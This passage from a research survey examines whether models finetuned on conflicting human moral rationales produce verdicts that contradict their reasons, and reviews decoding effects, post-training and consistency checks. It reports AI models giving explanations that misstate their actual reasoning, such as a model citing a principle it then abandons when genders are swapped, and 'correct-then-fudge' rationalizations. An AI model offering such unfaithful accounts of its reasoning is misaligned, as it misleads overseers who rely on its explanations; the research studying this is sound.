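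In a control experiment, Krestnikov trained the same networks on problems with no false derivations and compared the probability of the correct text with that of about 17 false alternatives. The largest network, with 86 million parameters, assigned 99.7% of the total probability to the correct text. The smallest, with 3.5 million, assigned it only 64.1% and spread the rest over false alternatives it had never seen. Developers usually finetune far larger models, so the exact numbers won't carry over, but human rationales are also much less regular than arithmetic.

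The mixture's proportions can also differ from those in the training data. When Krestnikov made the false derivations random instead of rule-based, the largest network assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct one, although both kinds were equally common in training. Annotators' idiosyncratic reasons might similarly receive less probability than their share of the training data. Krestnikov first attributed the preference to how easily a network can compress each kind of derivation, but two experiments designed to confirm this did not.

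### The order of writing can decide the verdict

Even a model that fits the mixture perfectly can give different verdicts depending on how developers generate text from it. With random sampling, the nurse's act comes out as acceptable 40% of the time, whether the model writes the verdict or the rationale first. But developers often use greedy decoding, where the model writes the most likely token at each step.

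Under greedy decoding, a verdict-first model starts with "Wrong", because that verdict has a probability of 0.6. It then gives one of the three objections, which are equally likely.

A rationale-first model starts with "It", as all five annotators do. For the next word, the model gives "comforts" a probability of 0.4 and "denies", "breaks" and "puts" 0.2 each. It therefore writes "It comforts him and harms nobody" and concludes that the act is acceptable.

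Both outputs are coherent, and each is the complete view of at least one annotator. Their verdicts differ only because of the order in which the model gives the verdict and the reason. Three annotators condemn the nurse for three different reasons, while D and E find her action acceptable for the same reason. "Acceptable. It comforts him and harms nobody" is therefore the most likely complete output, with a probability of 0.4 against at most 0.2 for any other, but greedy decoding misses it when the verdict comes first.

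A milder version of this happens whenever developers lower the *temperature*, which makes likely tokens even more likely. At temperature $T$, the model raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so they add up to 1. With $T = 0.5$, the verdict-first model outputs "wrong" 69% of the time, while the rationale-first model outputs "acceptable" 57% of the time.

The effect depends heavily on wording. If E had written "He dies happier for it", the comfort rationale would no longer have been ahead, even though no one's opinion had changed. Since real annotators rarely use identical sentences, a rationale-first model's verdict under greedy decoding will often depend on which opening phrase is most common. The most common phrase is a poor guide to the most common reason, and following it also differs from taking a majority vote on each premise of an argument.

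Anyone comparing the two orders should therefore check the decoding method before concluding that reasoning first changes a model's answer. Sampling at temperature 1 removes this artefact for a model that fits the mixture.

### What later training does to the mixture

Developers often train a model further after it has learned from human examples. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes outputs more probable if a separate reward model predicts that people will prefer them. The usual version also penalises the model for moving too far from where it started. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard formula for the best solution to this problem:

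$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) \, e^{\beta r(x, y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before this stage, $r(x, y)$ is the reward for output $y$, and a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty for change. If every output with one verdict earns $\Delta$ more reward than every output with the other, the odds of the better-rewarded verdict grow by a factor of $e^{\beta \Delta}$. In the nurse case, with $\beta \Delta = 2$, "acceptable" drops from 40% to 8%. A modest preference in the reward can nearly wipe out a view that two annotators in five hold.

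Multiplying the odds in this way leaves each remaining output as coherent as it was, but the formula applies to incoherent outputs too. Suppose that a finetuned model writes a blended argument 1% of the time and that the reward model scores it higher because it sounds balanced. If its advantage over every other output is $\beta \Delta = 4$, its share rises to 36%. Reward training could therefore make a rare failure common, or suppress it if the reward model penalizes the incoherence.

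Dierking and colleagues tested what happens when training favours one side. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions where cultural values conflict, such as individual autonomy and loyalty to a group. They finetuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to choose one side, and tried RLHF or a related method on two of these models. The models quickly came to choose that side by default, including on topics absent from training.

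The models also became worse at taking the other side when told to, mostly because they could no longer identify which answer expressed it. When the researchers gave the final Llama models a little extra training in matching answers to values, both abilities recovered from near zero to over 90% on new questions, while the models largely kept their trained default. The opposing view was evidently easy to recover, although part of the recovery may just be transfer between the two tasks, whose prompts were worded similarly.

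At some points in training, models that no longer chose the opposing answer could still argue for it in their own words. They lost the ability to choose a verdict and the ability to defend it at different speeds.

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) studies another kind of later training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR rewards a model for answers that a program can check are correct, as in maths and coding, and is a standard way to train models that reason at length. The paper compares RLVR models with RLHF models built on the same base, at five sizes from 8 to 671 billion parameters. The models estimated the share of annotators who would give a particular label when judging hate speech, emotions in posts, and which of two chatbot answers is more helpful.

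On items where annotators were strongly divided, the RLVR models won only 18% of the comparisons. Results on randomly chosen items were mixed. Reasoning itself is unlikely to be the problem, because RLHF models asked to reason step by step before answering won 70% of comparisons on the divided items against the same models answering directly. Ni and colleagues also read 40 outputs where an RLVR model and its RLHF counterpart gave different estimates. The RLVR model usually assumed that everyone would apply the labelling guidelines the same way, while the RLHF model considered people's different backgrounds.

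The disadvantage is smaller than the 18% suggests. Without worked examples in the prompt, the RLVR models' average error on divided items was 0.015 to 0.053 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than that of RLHF models reasoning step by step. On four of the five datasets, it was lower than that of RLHF models that answered directly. None of these models had been finetuned on rationales, so the study doesn't show what RLVR would do to a mixture that a model had already learned.

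Ni and colleagues also finetuned two small models to predict the share of annotators who chose each label. On the items that divided annotators, these models beat the best large models on most of the datasets. So models can learn the proportions of different verdicts quite well from human data. The study did not test whether models also match each rationale to the right verdict.

### The missing experiment

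The obvious test would be to train two otherwise identical models on the same cases, one with conflicting rationales and one with agreeing ones, and compare how often their outputs are incoherent. Searches in October 2026 found no published experiment of this kind.

In *The Free-Recipe Limit*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this, with experiments on competition mathematics. They split one pool of problems at random into two halves and wrote the answers as numerals in one half and in words in the other. For comparison, they trained the same base model with numerals in both halves. They tried both shuffling the halves together and training on one after the other.

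The order of the training data had a large effect on how the model wrote its answers when the conventions conflicted, but almost none in the comparison group. The effect was largest in a harsher version of the experiment, where the answers in one half were all too high by one. Of the answers that were right under either convention, 41% used the second convention after shuffled training, compared with 87% when the second half came last. The total number of such answers changed much less, so the conflict mostly affected which convention the model used, not how well it solved problems. Writing the convention into the input during training, a counterpart of annotator conditioning, removed the effect of order.

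If rationales behave the same way, a developer who trains on each annotator's whole file in turn will get a model that mostly imitates the last annotator. The weights in the mixture would then depend on the order of the files as well as on how much each annotator wrote. But each problem in this experiment appeared in only one half, so no problem had conflicting answers in training. The answers were also single numbers, with no rationales that could contradict them.

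Krestnikov's main experiments include conflicting derivations for the same problem, but they measure which derivation a network prefers, not whether a derivation's steps agree with its answer.

*Open-MOPD* (2026) tests a different kind of conflict, in which one model learns from three teacher models that specialise in maths, code and following instructions. Leaving out the 1%, 5% or 20% of tokens on which the teachers disagreed most lowered the total score by 0.52, 0.73 and 0.75 points respectively, which suggests that their disagreement was not the main cause of harm. This is weak evidence about annotators who hold opposite views on the same question, because specialists in different subjects have little reason to do so.

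Finetuning can make a model contradict itself even when the annotators behind its training data don't disagree, so a comparison group matters. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked models 175 clear questions 20 times each and used another language model to sort the answers into incompatible positions. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06 positions per question. Versions of GPT-4.1 finetuned on narrow material, such as insecure code or slanted answers about economics, were less consistent. Asked who it was, the insecure-code model gave five incompatible descriptions of itself.

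A model that perfectly reproduced the five annotators of the nurse case would score 1.96 positions on the same measure, if each verdict counts as one position. A high score could therefore mean that a model has learned human disagreement accurately or that narrow finetuning has damaged it. The two most inconsistent models in the study had also lost 20 and 16 points on a test of school mathematics, which suggests that finetuning had damaged them.

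The direct experiment would also have to separate the effect of conflict from the effect of variety. In the nurse case, one model could train on answers from A, B and C, and another on answers from A, B and D. Both training sets would include three different rationales, but only the second would include two verdicts. If the second model produced more mismatches across many such cases, the conflicting verdicts would be the likely cause.

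## How can one check that a verdict follows from its rationale?

Comparing a model trained on conflicting rationales with one trained on agreeing rationales would mean counting mismatches in thousands of outputs. People can read a few hundred by hand. Beyond that, researchers usually have another model do the judging. Most of the available checks come from other tasks, including natural language inference, spotting fake reviews and school mathematics. It helps to try them on one output that ought to fail:

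> Wrong. It comforts him and harms nobody.

Whether the rationale influenced the verdict is a separate question, which mostly takes other methods, such as probes of a model's internal states.

### Recovering the verdict from the rationale

The crudest check is to search the rationale for a stated conclusion. *Training-free retrieval-augmented generation with reinforced reasoning for flood damage nowcasting* (2026) does this for a model that predicts flood damage on a three-level scale. A program looks for a concluding statement about the damage and then for certain set phrases. It counts the output as misaligned if the level it finds differs from the prediction or if it finds no clear level. The nurse output would fail this check, but only because its rationale never states a conclusion, and "Wrong. It breaks the trust that nurses depend on" would fail for the same reason.

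A predictor that sees only the rationale can do better, because it learns from human examples which reasons go with which verdicts. Given "It comforts him and harms nobody", it would probably predict "acceptable". The model's verdict was "wrong", so the check flags the output. If the rationale is "He is dying", the predictor can only guess, because that reason could accompany either verdict.

*Leakage* is a more serious problem. It means that the rationale gives away the verdict, as in this version:

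> Wrong. It comforts him and harms nobody, so what she did was wrong.

The predictor can get the verdict from the last word without using the reason. The output then passes, although its reasoning is as bad as before.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to correct for this in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. They call the predictor a simulator because it simulates another model's choices. They used T5-Base, a small language model, as the simulator. During training, they randomly hid either the input or the explanation so that the simulator could later predict from one of them or from both.

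Their measure is the gain in the simulator's accuracy when it sees the rationale as well as the case. They calculate the gain separately for rationales that leak ($k = 1$) and rationales that don't ($k = 0$), then take the average of the two:

$$\mathrm{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i:\,k_i = k} \Big( \mathbb{1}[v_i \mid x_i, r_i] - \mathbb{1}[v_i \mid x_i] \Big), \qquad \mathrm{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\mathrm{LAS}_0 + \mathrm{LAS}_1).$$

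Here $v_i$ is the model's verdict on case $x_i$, $r_i$ is its rationale, and $n_k$ is the number of rationales in the group. $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the simulator correctly predicts the verdict from what follows the bar, and 0 otherwise. A rationale is leaking if the simulator can predict the verdict from the rationale alone.

Suppose the simulator predicts "wrong" from the nurse case alone, because most annotators call it wrong, but switches to "acceptable" when also given the comfort rationale. The rationale turned a correct prediction into an incorrect one, so it scores −1. B's rationale about trust scores 0, because the simulator was already right without it. An average near zero can therefore mean that the rationales are useless or that the verdicts were easy to predict without them.

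Weighting the two groups equally also lets a few rationales strongly affect the score. Hase and colleagues estimate that human explanations leak about 97% of the time in e-SNLI and about 85% of the time in CoS-E, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. If the leaking 97% raised accuracy by 2 points and the other 3% lowered it by 20, the score would be −9, even though the explanations raised accuracy slightly overall.

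Rates this high show that the definition covers much more than restating the verdict. "It breaks the trust that nurses depend on" also leaks, because anyone can tell which verdict it supports. Hase and colleagues don't consider leakage a defect in itself. A rationale that points clearly to one verdict makes mismatches easier to find, and only literal restatement of the verdict hinders the search.

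The measure detected explanations that a model wrote without regard to its own label. Hase and colleagues trained two versions of a model that gives its label and its explanation as separate outputs. On e-SNLI, the version that was not given its label before explaining scored −15.83 percentage points, because its non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the simulator. The version that was given its label scored 4.34, about the same as the 4.31 for human explanations.

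Hase and colleagues also asked people to rate the explanations, but the ratings barely correlated with the score. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the simulator could infer the label from the explanation alone, so the raters may have favored explanations that leaked the label.

### From the same case to a related one

Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, tested four measures of this family, including one close to Hase and colleagues' and the one Wiegreffe and colleagues used. Their main test used a rationale containing only the model's own label. They reasoned that a good measure should give this rationale the highest score, because nothing could be more consistent with a label than the label itself. The score should also change when the rationale's meaning changes, and stay about the same whether or not the model under test is accurate.

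None of the existing measures met all three requirements. On e-SNLI, the measure close to Hase and colleagues' gave the restated label a gain of only 9.1 points, and changing the label's meaning moved the score by only 5.2 points. Chan and colleagues attributed this to knowledge the simulators had acquired in pretraining. A simulator trained from scratch gave the restated label 54.8 points and was far less affected by the model's accuracy, although on CoS-E it responded less to changes in meaning than one of the older measures did.

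Part of that difference arises because a simulator that can already predict 90% of the labels from the input can gain at most ten percentage points, even from a rationale that states the answer. But Chan and colleagues also saw that a rationale that just restates the label gets the top score, though it gives almost no information about how the model reasoned. A better simulator would not fix this problem, and they recommended that the field move beyond such measures.

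One approach is to deal directly with leakage, where a rationale gives away its verdict. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) measures how much new information a rationale supplies in support of its label, using predictors that resist the giveaway clues a small model could exploit. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) detects where a model's reasoning already contains the answer and removes the affected results. Its detectors had F1 scores (which combine missed leaks and false alarms, with 1 being perfect) of 0.82 for mathematics, 0.75 for science questions and 0.70 for questions from a law school admission test, so some leaks will get through.

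The other is to predict the model's verdict on a *related* case. A restated verdict is not much help there, because the new verdict may be different. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had predictor models guess another model's answer to a slightly changed question, first without and then with its explanation of the original answer. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

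$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, the *normalized simulatability gain* is 0.33, because they remove a third of the errors. Dividing by the room for improvement also corrects for the ceiling that affected the older measures. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same pair of predictions but keeps the background text fixed and changes only the question about it.

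Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped predict its answers, with gains between 11.0% and 36.5%, but about 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on and explained that when the numbers are equal, it follows the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

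On the nurse case, this method could expose a rationale that passes the simpler checks, such as B's if the words "though he has not" alone produced the verdict. If an old friend of the patient takes the nurse's place, the rationale suggests "acceptable", but the model's verdict is still "wrong". The method is less suited to a plain mismatch, because it's hard to say what "Wrong. It comforts him and harms nobody" implies about any other case.

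This check can also penalize a model that imitates several annotators correctly. Suppose the model gives B's answer about the nurse and then judges the friend. B would no longer object, but A and C would, so a model that reproduces all five annotators outputs "wrong" 40% of the time. A predictor that relied on B's reason would be mistaken just as often, even though both answers were coherent. Conditioning the model on one annotator removes this problem, because both answers should then reflect that person's view. Mayne and colleagues took a single output for each question, so some of the misleading explanations they found may also be due to chance.

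The more recent *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports less encouraging results. Explanations from two Qwen models did not help any of five simulators predict the models' behaviour. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves, they helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, because the explanations' confident, specific claims were often wrong. The paper suggests that different tasks may explain why its results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues. So the method may not work for moral rationales, and would need to be tested on them.

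### Measuring the rationale as evidence

A rationale-only predictor names a verdict but doesn't measure how strongly the rationale favours it. Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, do measure this. Their prediction–explanation consistency score compares how likely a model is to write the rationale $r$ after the verdict it gave, $v$, and after the opposite verdict, $\neg v$:

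$$C(r) = \log \frac{P(r \mid x, v)}{P(r \mid x, \neg v)}.$$

The score is positive if the rationale is more likely after the verdict it accompanies than after the other verdict. A score near zero means that the rationale fits both verdicts about equally well. In one example, GPT-4 gave essentially the same reason for judging a hotel review genuine and for judging it fake, which was that the review used a lot of positive language.

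By Bayes' rule, the score also equals the change in the log-odds of the verdict once the model has read the rationale:

$$C'(r) = \log \frac{P(v \mid x, r)}{P(\neg v \mid x, r)} - \log \frac{P(v \mid x)}{P(\neg v \mid x)}.$$

Zhao and Daumé used this second form because the probability of a whole explanation is hard to estimate and depends on its length. They treated scores above 2 as consistent and scores below 0 as inconsistent.

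Suppose a judge model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.6 from the nurse case alone, and 0.1 after reading that the lie comforts him and harms nobody. With natural logarithms, the mismatch scores

$$\ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} - \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = -2.6,$$

which is a clear failure. If B's rationale raises the probability of "wrong" to 0.95, it scores 2.5 and passes. The judge sees the case as well, so a rationale that makes little sense on its own can still score well. The blended argument, in which nurses start repeating harmless lies, would probably pass too, since it does favour "wrong".

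Zhao and Daumé finetuned three models to detect fake hotel and product reviews and then had them explain their predictions. Most of each model's explanations scored below zero, which, taken at face value, means they were evidence against the predictions they were supposed to justify. The share was 85.6% for Mistral-7B, 75.4% for Llama-2-13B and 61.7% for Yi-1.5-9B.

There is a mathematical reason to doubt that reading. If a model samples rationales from its own distribution, the average of the first form cannot be negative, because it is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, like the one in the training loss. Yet the average scores in the second form were as low as −5.6 for hotel reviews and −6.5 for product reviews, both for Mistral. The two forms are equal only if a model's probabilities obey Bayes' rule across differently worded prompts, which is not guaranteed.

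The models' overconfidence could explain much of the gap. Zhao and Daumé finetuned them to classify reviews without explanations. Suppose such a model gives its answer a probability of 99.9% from the review alone and 95% when an explanation follows. The score is −4.0, although the original answer is still by far the most likely. Any unfamiliar text might have lowered the model's confidence. Repeating the test with a neutral sentence in place of the explanation would show how much of the drop comes from the explanation's content.

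The scores also depend on the prompt's wording. Zhao and Daumé compared three versions of the prompt and describe the scores as relatively robust. Confidence intervals for the rank correlation between versions (Kendall's tau) ranged from 0.21–0.33 to 0.52–0.60, which means that two versions put roughly 60% to 80% of pairs of explanations in the same order. That may be enough to compare averages, but it is weak grounds for rejecting a single output.

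A model that scores its own rationales can also fail to detect mismatches. If it never learned which rationales go with which verdicts, it would assign the comfort rationale the same probability after "wrong" as after "acceptable", and all its outputs, including the mismatched ones, would score exactly zero. A separate judge is safer for testing a finetuned model, though Zhao and Daumé had good reason to use the model's own scores, since they also wanted a training signal.

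### Continuing the argument without correcting it

Another option is to hide the verdict and have a judge continue the reasoning to its conclusion. Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, developed this check for wrong answers in school mathematics and call the property it tests *forward consistency*. They removed the answer from a student's flawed solution and told a model to continue exactly as the student had started, mistakes included. The solution passes if the model reaches the student's wrong answer. The students were simulated, since the tutoring examples came from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

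The results on 587 solutions depended heavily on the judge:

| Judge | Student's wrong answer | Correct answer | Some other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, shown five examples | 25.7% | 70.7% | 3.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b, shown five examples (best prompted model) | 61.7% | 22.3% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, finetuned for the task | 70.2% | 4.6% | 25.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6, one of the most capable models in the comparison, was one of the worst judges. It kept repairing the solutions despite instructions not to, and a judge that does this gives an answer that no longer depends on where the student's argument leads. The small finetuned model rarely repaired anything, because Ikram and colleagues had trained it on 2,220 examples of continuing flawed work. But it may also have learned which mistakes are typical for a given kind of problem, so some of its matches may depend little on the student's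 reasoning. One could measure this by giving it the problems without the solutions.

Moral cases have no answer key, but a judge can still favour a verdict, and repair can then cause errors in both directions. Given the rationale "It comforts him and harms nobody", a judge that disapproves of lying to patients might add, "but it is still a lie, so it was wrong". That conclusion matches the stated verdict, so the judge misses the mismatch between the verdict and the original rationale. A judge that approves of kind lies might similarly explain away B's objection and flag an output whose verdict does follow from its rationale.

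Ikram and colleagues tested only wrong answers, which a judge would seldom reach by solving the problem properly. Researchers could do something similar for moral cases by first recording the judge's verdict on each case without showing it a rationale, and then relying mainly on outputs whose verdict contradicts the judge's own. If the judge's own verdict is that the nurse acted acceptably, but it completes B's reasoning with "wrong", the reasoning probably produced that second verdict.

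The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4 write 26,584 explanations for known wrong answers. Another model gave 67.3% of them the top mark for realism, but only 42.9% led the finetuned judge to the intended answer. The judge's own error must explain some of the shortfall, since it also missed about 30% of the original solutions. Even so, an explanation's sounding like a student was poor evidence that it led to the student's answer.

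Some of the explanations reach the right answer and then change it to match an incorrect target. In one problem, a woman buys a package of spoons, uses three, receives five more and ends up with 12. The explanation correctly calculates that the package held ten, but the target answer was four, so it then subtracts six, a number that appears nowhere in the problem. Ikram and colleagues call this pattern "correct-then-fudge" and link it to post-hoc rationalization.

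The forward consistency check hides only the end of the text, so it can miss a forced step that comes earlier. One explanation that passed all the filters calculates a speed of 90 miles per hour, then replaces it with 60 on the grounds that the driver had already been driving at 60. A similar moral rationale would be "It comforts him and harms nobody, but she still shouldn't have done it." Almost any judge would continue that text with the verdict "wrong", even though the reasons given support the opposite verdict.

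### Translating the rationale into logic

The strictest standard is entailment, which means that the verdict has to be true if the premises are. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement*, built a system called Logic-Explainer that applies it to moral statements such as "I crushed the frog". All the statements describe something unacceptable. The task is to explain which of six kinds of moral norm, such as care, fairness or authority, the act violates. The system works as follows:

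1. A language tool identifies who did what to whom, and GPT-3.5 writes a list of premises and names the violated norm.
2. GPT-3.5 translates the premises into Prolog, a programming language for logic.
3. A solver starts from each possible violation and works backwards, looking for premises that prove it.
4. If the solver proves the violation that GPT-3.5 named, the explanation counts as valid. Otherwise the system keeps the premises that the proof used, has GPT-3.5 add missing ones and reconsider the violation, and tries again.

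When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step without Logic-Explainer, 22.9% of its explanations were valid on 166 easier statements and 10.3% on 145 harder ones. With Logic-Explainer, these figures rose to 65.1% and 55.2% after three rounds of revision. The solver's feedback accounts for only part of the improvement. Before any revision, 40.4% and 31.7% of Logic-Explainer's explanations were already valid, apparently because its prompt was more structured.

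"Valid" also has a weaker meaning here than in logic, because the solver treats two terms as interchangeable if their numerical representations are similar enough. In the frog example, it goes from crushing to compression to a "pushing force", which it then accepts as "physical harm" with a similarity of 0.823. But harmless acts, such as pushing a child on a swing, also involve a pushing force. A valid explanation can also name the wrong norm. After three rounds, the system's F1 scores for identifying the violation were 57.6 and 58.6 out of 100, compared with 85.1 and 83.4 for people.

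The nurse mismatch would probably fail on the first attempt, because comfort and the absence of harm don't prove any violation. It could then pass after the revision step, since GPT-3.5 might add that lying to a patient is dishonest. The revised explanation would be better, but it would no longer be the one under test, so anyone using such a system as a check should record the result before any revision.

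B's rationale would also fail on the first attempt. "It breaks the trust that nurses depend on" entails "wrong" only with a further premise, such as "whatever breaks that trust is wrong". B left that premise out because readers would supply it, as people normally do when they give reasons. Quan and colleagues examined a sample of invalid explanations and found that 82.1% lacked only a plausible premise, while the rest contained no discernible argument. So most failures of this test are not mismatches.

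Adding premises freely makes the test too easy, because any rationale entails any verdict once somebody adds "if this rationale is true, then this verdict is right". Even the mismatch becomes valid with the premise "whatever comforts a patient and harms nobody is wrong". That premise is absurd, but a solver can't detect this. The translation may still be useful for making such premises explicit, so that an annotator can say whether they accept them.

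Moral reasons also have to be weighed against each other, and this is harder to fix. Take C's fuller answer, "Wrong. It comforts him, but it puts words in his son's mouth." A direct translation into rules might be:

```
acceptable(X) :- comforts(X).
wrong(X) :- puts_words_in_mouth(X).
```

The nurse's lie both gives comfort and puts words in someone's mouth, so the solver proves that it was acceptable and that it was wrong. Moral reasons often give way to stronger ones, but strict entailment doesn't allow this, because adding premises never undoes a proof. C would need a rule for when putting words in someone's mouth matters more than comfort, but may have only a judgment about this case.

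Logic-Explainer largely avoids the difficulty because its rules only define violations and every statement contains a violation. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that it can't reason precisely about dilemmas. Contested cases are often dilemmas, so a strict logical test would probably reject many sound rationales in the data where annotators disagree.

### How many flagged outputs are real mismatches

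Whatever the check, its errors matter more when mismatches are rare. Suppose that 5% of a model's outputs are mismatched and that a judge is right 90% of the time, both on mismatched outputs and on sound ones. For 1,000 outputs, the expected numbers are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Sound | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flagged outputs (32%) are real mismatches. Counting every flagged output as a mismatch would give a mismatch rate of 14%, nearly three times the true rate.

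Hase and colleagues' data show a similar pattern. Three of the researchers took the place of the T5 simulator on 600 examples and made the predictions themselves. Of the 85 explanations that had turned a correct prediction by T5 into an incorrect one, only 23 did the same to the researchers' predictions, and most of the others caused errors only in T5's predictions.

If the judge's accuracy is known, the true rate is easy to recover. With a false alarm rate $f$ and a catch rate $c$, a flagged share $s$ corresponds to a mismatch rate of

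$$\frac{s - f}{c - f} = \frac{0.14 - 0.10}{0.90 - 0.10} = 0.05.$$

This corrects the total but doesn't identify which outputs are mismatched. A second judge could review the flagged ones to find out. If it were equally accurate and made its errors independently, 81% of the outputs that both judges flagged would be real mismatches. Two language models trained on similar text are unlikely to make independent errors, so it would be better to have people read the flagged outputs, along with a sample of the rest.

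The correction fails if the judge's false alarm rate differs between the models being compared. Rationales for contested cases may more often concede something to the other side, as C's fuller answer does, and a judge could easily mistake a concession for a contradiction. Suppose two models both have a true mismatch rate of 5%, but the judge's false alarm rate is 10% for the model trained on agreeing rationales and 13% for the model trained on conflicting ones. The judge would flag 14% of the first model's outputs and about 17% of the second's, and a reader could wrongly conclude that conflicting training data caused more mismatches.

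Researchers can test the judge on human rationales that their writers have confirmed. They reverse the verdict on half of these to measure how often the judge catches a mismatch, and leave the other half unchanged to measure how often it reports a mismatch where there is none. They should measure both rates separately for contested and uncontested cases. Before the test, people should read the reversed examples, because a rationale like "He is dying" may support the new verdict just as well as the old one.

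## Does the training teach rationales that contradict the verdict?

Rationale finetuning will teach a model mismatches between rationale and verdict if the training examples contain them, and developers can create such examples by accident even when every annotator is coherent. It is unknown whether conflict between annotators also leads a model to produce mismatches that its training examples don't contain. None of the experiments described here trained a model on opposing human verdicts for the same case, though several found that reasons and answers were only loosely connected in data with one accepted answer per item.

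Running the same check on the training pairs and the model's outputs would help separate contradictions learned from the data from those the model adds. If 40% of the pairs and 45% of the outputs fail, the model has probably added about five percentage points. The comparison works best with outputs sampled at temperature 1, because greedy decoding can turn a common mistake in the data into the only answer a model gives.

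### Mismatches that come from assembling the data

Many datasets keep only one label per case, so a developer with the nurse data might attach the majority verdict, "wrong", to all five rationales. The examples from D and E would then read "Wrong. It comforts him and harms nobody", and 40% of the training pairs would be contradictory. A model that learned this data perfectly would contradict itself in 40% of its sampled answers. Under greedy decoding, it would contradict itself every time, because the comfort rationale has the most common opening.

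This mistake can also make the check unreliable. A predictor that sees only the rationale, if trained on the same pairs, would learn to treat comfort as a reason for the verdict "wrong", at least in cases like this one, and so would fail to flag the contradictory outputs. The predictor needs to be trained on the annotators' original pairs instead.

A second way of assembling the data keeps every verdict and rationale as written but loses the link between them. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, trained a single T5 model on two tasks, predicting the label and writing the rationale. A prefix on the input determines which of the two the model produces. The loss is

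$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the rationale task. Each term depends on the input and on its own target, so the sum doesn't reward a rationale for matching the label. The method's appeal is that developers can skip the rationale in use and still benefit from having trained on it. With an eighth of the e-SNLI data, it produced more accurate labels than ordinary finetuning did with all of it.

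Suppose a developer trains such a model on the nurse case, then asks it for a verdict and a rationale separately. If the model has learned both tasks perfectly and the two draws are independent, 48% of its outputs will be mismatched. A model that never learned which rationales go with which verdicts would have the same mismatch rate. Greedy decoding again gives the contradictory output every time.

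The 48% mismatch rate assumes full independence, and nobody has measured it. Separate-task models use the same parameters for both tasks. Sharing parameters can't coordinate two random draws, but whatever makes a model more likely to output "wrong" on a case may also make it more likely to generate objections. If each had a 90% probability, the mismatch rate would be only 18%, although the model would no longer reproduce the annotators' split.

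Both errors become rarer as annotators agree more. Suppose a share $p$ of annotators give the majority verdict and every rationale supports its writer's own verdict. Attaching the majority verdict to every rationale then makes $1-p$ of the pairs contradictory, while drawing the verdict and rationale independently makes $2p(1-p)$ of them contradictory.

| Annotators who give the majority verdict | Majority verdict attached to every rationale | Verdict and rationale drawn independently |
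|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 48% |
| 75% | 25% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 10% | 18% |

Consensus in the Moral Dilemma Dataset is spread almost evenly between 50% and 100%, and on similar data the two errors would average roughly 25% and 33%. Both rates are far higher than the share of explanations that the VariErr annotators failed to confirm, so a developer who finds many mismatches should check how the examples were put together before blaming the annotators or the model.

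Hsieh and colleagues used data with no conflict between people. The rationales came from PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, and the benchmarks had one correct answer per question. But in one setting, people supplied the labels while PaLM supplied rationales justifying its own answers. Wherever PaLM's answer differed from the human label, the student model would have learned a label and a rationale that disagreed.

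### Separate tasks on real data

A medical study offers some evidence on how separate tasks work in practice. In *Reason2Decide*, Hasan, Bashier and colleagues (2025) trained T5 models on nurses' notes from a telephone health line in Alberta. The models recommended one of 12 levels of care, from staying at home to going to an emergency department, and explained the recommendation. A language model then scored 2,000 outputs from 1 to 5 for how well the rationale justified the recommendation.

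Models trained with Hsieh and colleagues' method averaged 3.96 to 4.19, depending on their size and how the researchers chose the final version. Models given their own recommendation as input before explaining it averaged 4.26 to 4.43. In one example, a separate-task model wrote that an infant's gasping episodes "require immediate evaluation", but recommended seeing a doctor within 24 hours.

The average scores can't be turned into a mismatch rate, and no person checked the judge. The better models also had an extra stage of training on rationales, so giving them the recommendation may not explain the whole difference. Still, the separate-task models produced at least some contradictions even though the data had no conflict. Each note had one recommendation, and for the main comparison a language model wrote the rationales to explain it.

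The method that Hasan and colleagues propose has a small error in how it assembles training examples. Late in training, the model explains its own predicted recommendation in 90% of examples, but the target is still the rationale written for the correct recommendation. Whenever the prediction is wrong, the model is trained to justify one recommendation with reasons for another. The scores improved anyway, perhaps because few predictions on the training notes were wrong, or because neighbouring levels of care often share reasons.

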